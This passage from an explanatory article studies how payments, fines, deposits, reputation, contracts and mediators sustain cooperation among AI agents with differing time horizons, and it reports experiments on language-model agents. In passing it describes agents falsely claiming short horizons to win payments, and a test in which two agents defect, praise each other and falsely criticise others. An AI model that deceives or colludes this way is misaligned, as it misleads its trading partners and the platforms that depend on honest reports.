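Payments between agents give them an incentive to understate their horizons rather than overstate them. An agent with a discount factor of δ = 1/2 would cooperate without payment, but it can gain by claiming to be short-sighted so that others pay it to cooperate. A platform can avoid this problem without knowing any agent's horizon by charging every agent the same fee each round and refunding it to those that cooperate.

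If an agent receives a payment of 0.25 points for cooperating, whatever its partner does, cooperating is worthwhile only if the agent is certain that its partner will cooperate too. With a payment of 0.5, the agent needs to believe there is at least a 60% chance that its partner will cooperate. With a payment of 1, cooperating is never worse than defecting, so the agent's beliefs about its partner no longer matter.

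A fine for defecting has the same effect. An agent with δ = 1/4 that is sure of its partner will cooperate if the fine for an unprovoked defection is immediate and more than 1/3 of a point. This threshold matches the payment, because 0.25 points in every round are worth 1/3 of a point to that agent. A fine of 1 point is enough whatever the agent believes about its partner. These figures assume the platform detects every defection. If it detects one in four, the fine must be four times as large. A platform that can't tell a padded order from a bad delivery will also fine honest agents.

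A deposit works less well, because an agent that defects loses only a later repayment. For an agent with δ = 1/4, the deposit must be at least 1.33 points if the repayment is due next round, 5.33 if it is two rounds away and 341 if it is five rounds away. The agent would refuse even the 5.33 deposit, because the repayment is worth only 0.33 to it now. That is a net loss of 5, and lasting cooperation is worth only 4 to it. A deposit therefore has less effect on agents with shorter horizons, which are the ones that need the extra incentive.

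A platform can solve this by returning the deposit as soon as it has checked each order, or by requiring an agent that defects to top up its deposit immediately. Deposits work better for patient agents with private deadlines. Such an agent gains 1 point by padding its last order, so at δ = 0.9 a deposit of 1.11, repaid one round after that order, is enough to stop it.

A fine or payment can influence an agent only if the agent's objective includes it. If the platform bills the firm for a fine next quarter, a purchasing agent that maximises this quarter's result has no incentive to avoid the fine, even though the firm does.

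### Trading over time

Different horizons can also create gains that equally patient agents wouldn't have. Suppose A has δ = 0.9 and B has δ = 0.6. A gives B 1 point now, and B gives back 1.4 points next round. Today, A values those 1.4 points at 1.26 and B values them at 0.84, so both gain. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, credit Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) with showing that such differences can enlarge the set of payoffs that repeated play can sustain. The patient player supports the less patient one early on and collects its share later.

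The less patient agent has to repay after it has already benefited, so it may not repay in full. At δ = 0.6, B will repay, because repaying and continuing to cooperate is worth 6.1, while defecting without repaying is worth 5.5. At δ = 0.5, B would promise up to 2 points but would later willingly repay only 1. A needs at least 1.11, so the trade fails unless someone else enforces it. Trading over time therefore adds to the gains of agents that could already cooperate, but doesn't by itself make infeasible cooperation feasible.

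Bahmani and colleagues study a case without this difficulty, in which one agent carries out a plan on behalf of several people with different discount factors. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. In the year they expand it, each loses $1 million instead, and from then on each earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor δ is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the results of the researchers' formula, in millions of dollars, for different waiting times.

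| Years before expanding | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but their combined total is highest if they wait two years before expanding. Waiting costs Alice relatively little and doesn't make anything Bob dislikes happen sooner. Bob still does slightly worse than if they never expanded, so Alice would have to pay him at least $0.28 million at the start to get him to agree. Her gain of $0.89 million more than covers this.

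The hotel is the same in year one as in year two, but the best plan depends on how much time has passed, so an agent that looks only at the current state can't follow it. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a program can compute the best plan efficiently (in polynomial time), provided that the discount factors aren't extremely close together. Finding the best plan that ignores elapsed time is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general, and the resulting plan is worse.

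The planner has to know both discount factors, so it is useful only after disclosure or testing has revealed them. It also has to stick to its plan. After two years, the owners face the same choice they faced at the start, and a new calculation would again favor waiting two years. If the agent recalculated every year, it would never expand the hotel.

### Reputation and gossip

An agent that changes partners every round can't retaliate against a bad partner, but it can warn others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tested this with nine language-model agents that never met the same partner twice. In each round, one agent could give up 1 point so that another received 5. The recipient then posted a public message about that choice in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. In theory, such messages can sustain cooperation if the discount factor δ is at least 1/5, the giver's loss divided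 by the recipient's gain.

Without messages, the four reasoning models never cooperated at δ = 0.99. With messages, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode cooperated every time, o4-mini 98% of the time, Kimi-K2 73% and Qwen3-235B 69%. In a simulated market with public reviews, sellers running on the same DeepSeek model supplied high-quality goods 99% of the time, compared with 11% without reviews.

At δ = 0.1, below the threshold, DeepSeek's cooperation fell to 0%, o4-mini's to 1% and Qwen's to 4%. Gossip therefore doesn't make cooperation feasible for very short-sighted agents, which place almost no value on their reputation with future partners. The other five models cooperated more than the theory predicts. Kimi-K2 cooperated 52% of the time, and the four chat models, which answer without extended reasoning, ranged from 24% (LLaMA 4 Maverick) to 100% (GPT-4o mini). All the agents in a run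 had the same stated δ, so the experiment doesn't show how gossip works among agents with different horizons.

In one test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the messages with their own experience. Replacing the messages with a bare 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation when the agents had not agreed what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even when the meaning was agreed. A marketplace that publishes ratings should therefore define what each rating means and let agents explain the ratings they give.

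Reputation did much worse in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *CoopEval* put six models in four games that reward defection, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 in single games and 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly. When they changed partners each round and could see a new partner's recent moves, they averaged 0.32. The average fell to 0.23 when they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

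*CoopEval* mixed different models in one population and showed them only three past rounds and no verbal judgements. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, each population ran on a single model, the gains from cooperation were larger, and the prompts explained how to reason about long-term incentives. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The models in *CoopEval* also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good reputation went unrewarded. Reputation worked slightly better when further rounds were less likely. Publishing records may therefore not produce cooperation among agents from several vendors.

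### Contracts and mediators

A binding contract can make cooperation worthwhile even when neither agent cares about the future. Suppose an agent that defects on a cooperator must pay its partner 1.5 points. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, so neither agent needs to know the other's horizon. Any payment above 1 point has this effect.

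A mediator achieves the same result without payments. Each agent can let the mediator choose its move, and both agents know in advance how it will choose. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that agent. An agent that delegates gets 3 if its partner also delegates, and never does worse than it would by defecting.

Contracts and mediators had the best results in *CoopEval*, with averages of 0.80 and 0.70. Each model proposed a contract or a mediator, all voted for the proposals they approved of, and the winner took effect if the models then accepted the contract or delegated to the mediator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Mediators did less well than contracts mainly because the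 two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if all players had simply cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. A model that drafts or accepts terms carelessly can pay its partner for cooperation that would have benefited both anyway. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so the averages for individual models are uncertain. Newer models have also replaced most of the six models tested.

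They also simulated users who keep switching to whichever model earns the most. In single games, this switching drove out the more cooperative models. With contracts, mediators or repeated play with the same partner, switching raised the average to 0.99 or more. Competition between vendors therefore need not undermine cooperation if marketplace rules already reward it.

Jackson and Wilkie proved, as Tewolde and colleagues note, that payments each player promises on its own don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so both agents should have to accept the terms before they take effect. Haupt and colleagues studied learning agents and found forms of contract that rule out inefficient outcomes but can divide the gains very unequally. If everyone rejects the contract, universal defection remains an equilibrium.

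Contracts and mediators both need someone who can see the agents' moves and enforce the terms. A purchasing contract doesn't help if nobody can check what a factory really needed, and a mediator has to control the orders of every agent that delegates to it. Both measures also work just as well for sellers that want to collude, so a platform should decide which agreements it will enforce.

### Matching the measure to the cause

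The table also includes the measures from earlier sections.

| Measure | Cause it treats | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small first stakes | Each agent doubts that the other will cooperate | Smaller gains in the first rounds | Nearly every agent passes the trial, and many defect when the stakes rise |
| Certified minimum δ | Patient agents can't recognise each other | Audits, and repeated checks for changed settings | Certified agents defect as often as others |
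| Private or staggered end dates | Both agents know the same last round | Less warning before a partner leaves | Cooperation drops on the same dates across many pairs |
| Faster feedback on moves | Punishment comes too late to deter | Monitoring and communication | Cooperation stays low when the delay is short |
| Training with varied partners and horizons | The agent never learned to cooperate | More training and testing | The agent defects against a known tit-for-tat program |
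| Payment for each honest round | An agent's horizon is too short | A transfer in every round | Patient agents claim to be short-sighted |
| Immediate fine | An agent's horizon is too short | Inspections, and fines for honest mistakes | Defections move to wherever nobody checks |
| Deposit | A patient agent would defect in its last round | Money tied up | Short-sighted agents refuse to pay it, or defect and forfeit it |
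| Trading over time | Agents with different horizons miss possible gains | The patient agent's risk of not being repaid | The other agent defects when repayment is due |
| Reputation and gossip | Partners change too often to retaliate | False reports and loss of privacy | Agents with good records get no better treatment |
| Binding contract | Short horizons, or doubts about the partner | Drafting, verification and enforcement | Agents reject the terms, or one side takes most of the gain |
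| Mediator | Short horizons, or doubts about the partner | Giving a third party control of the moves | Agents don't delegate even when they would gain |
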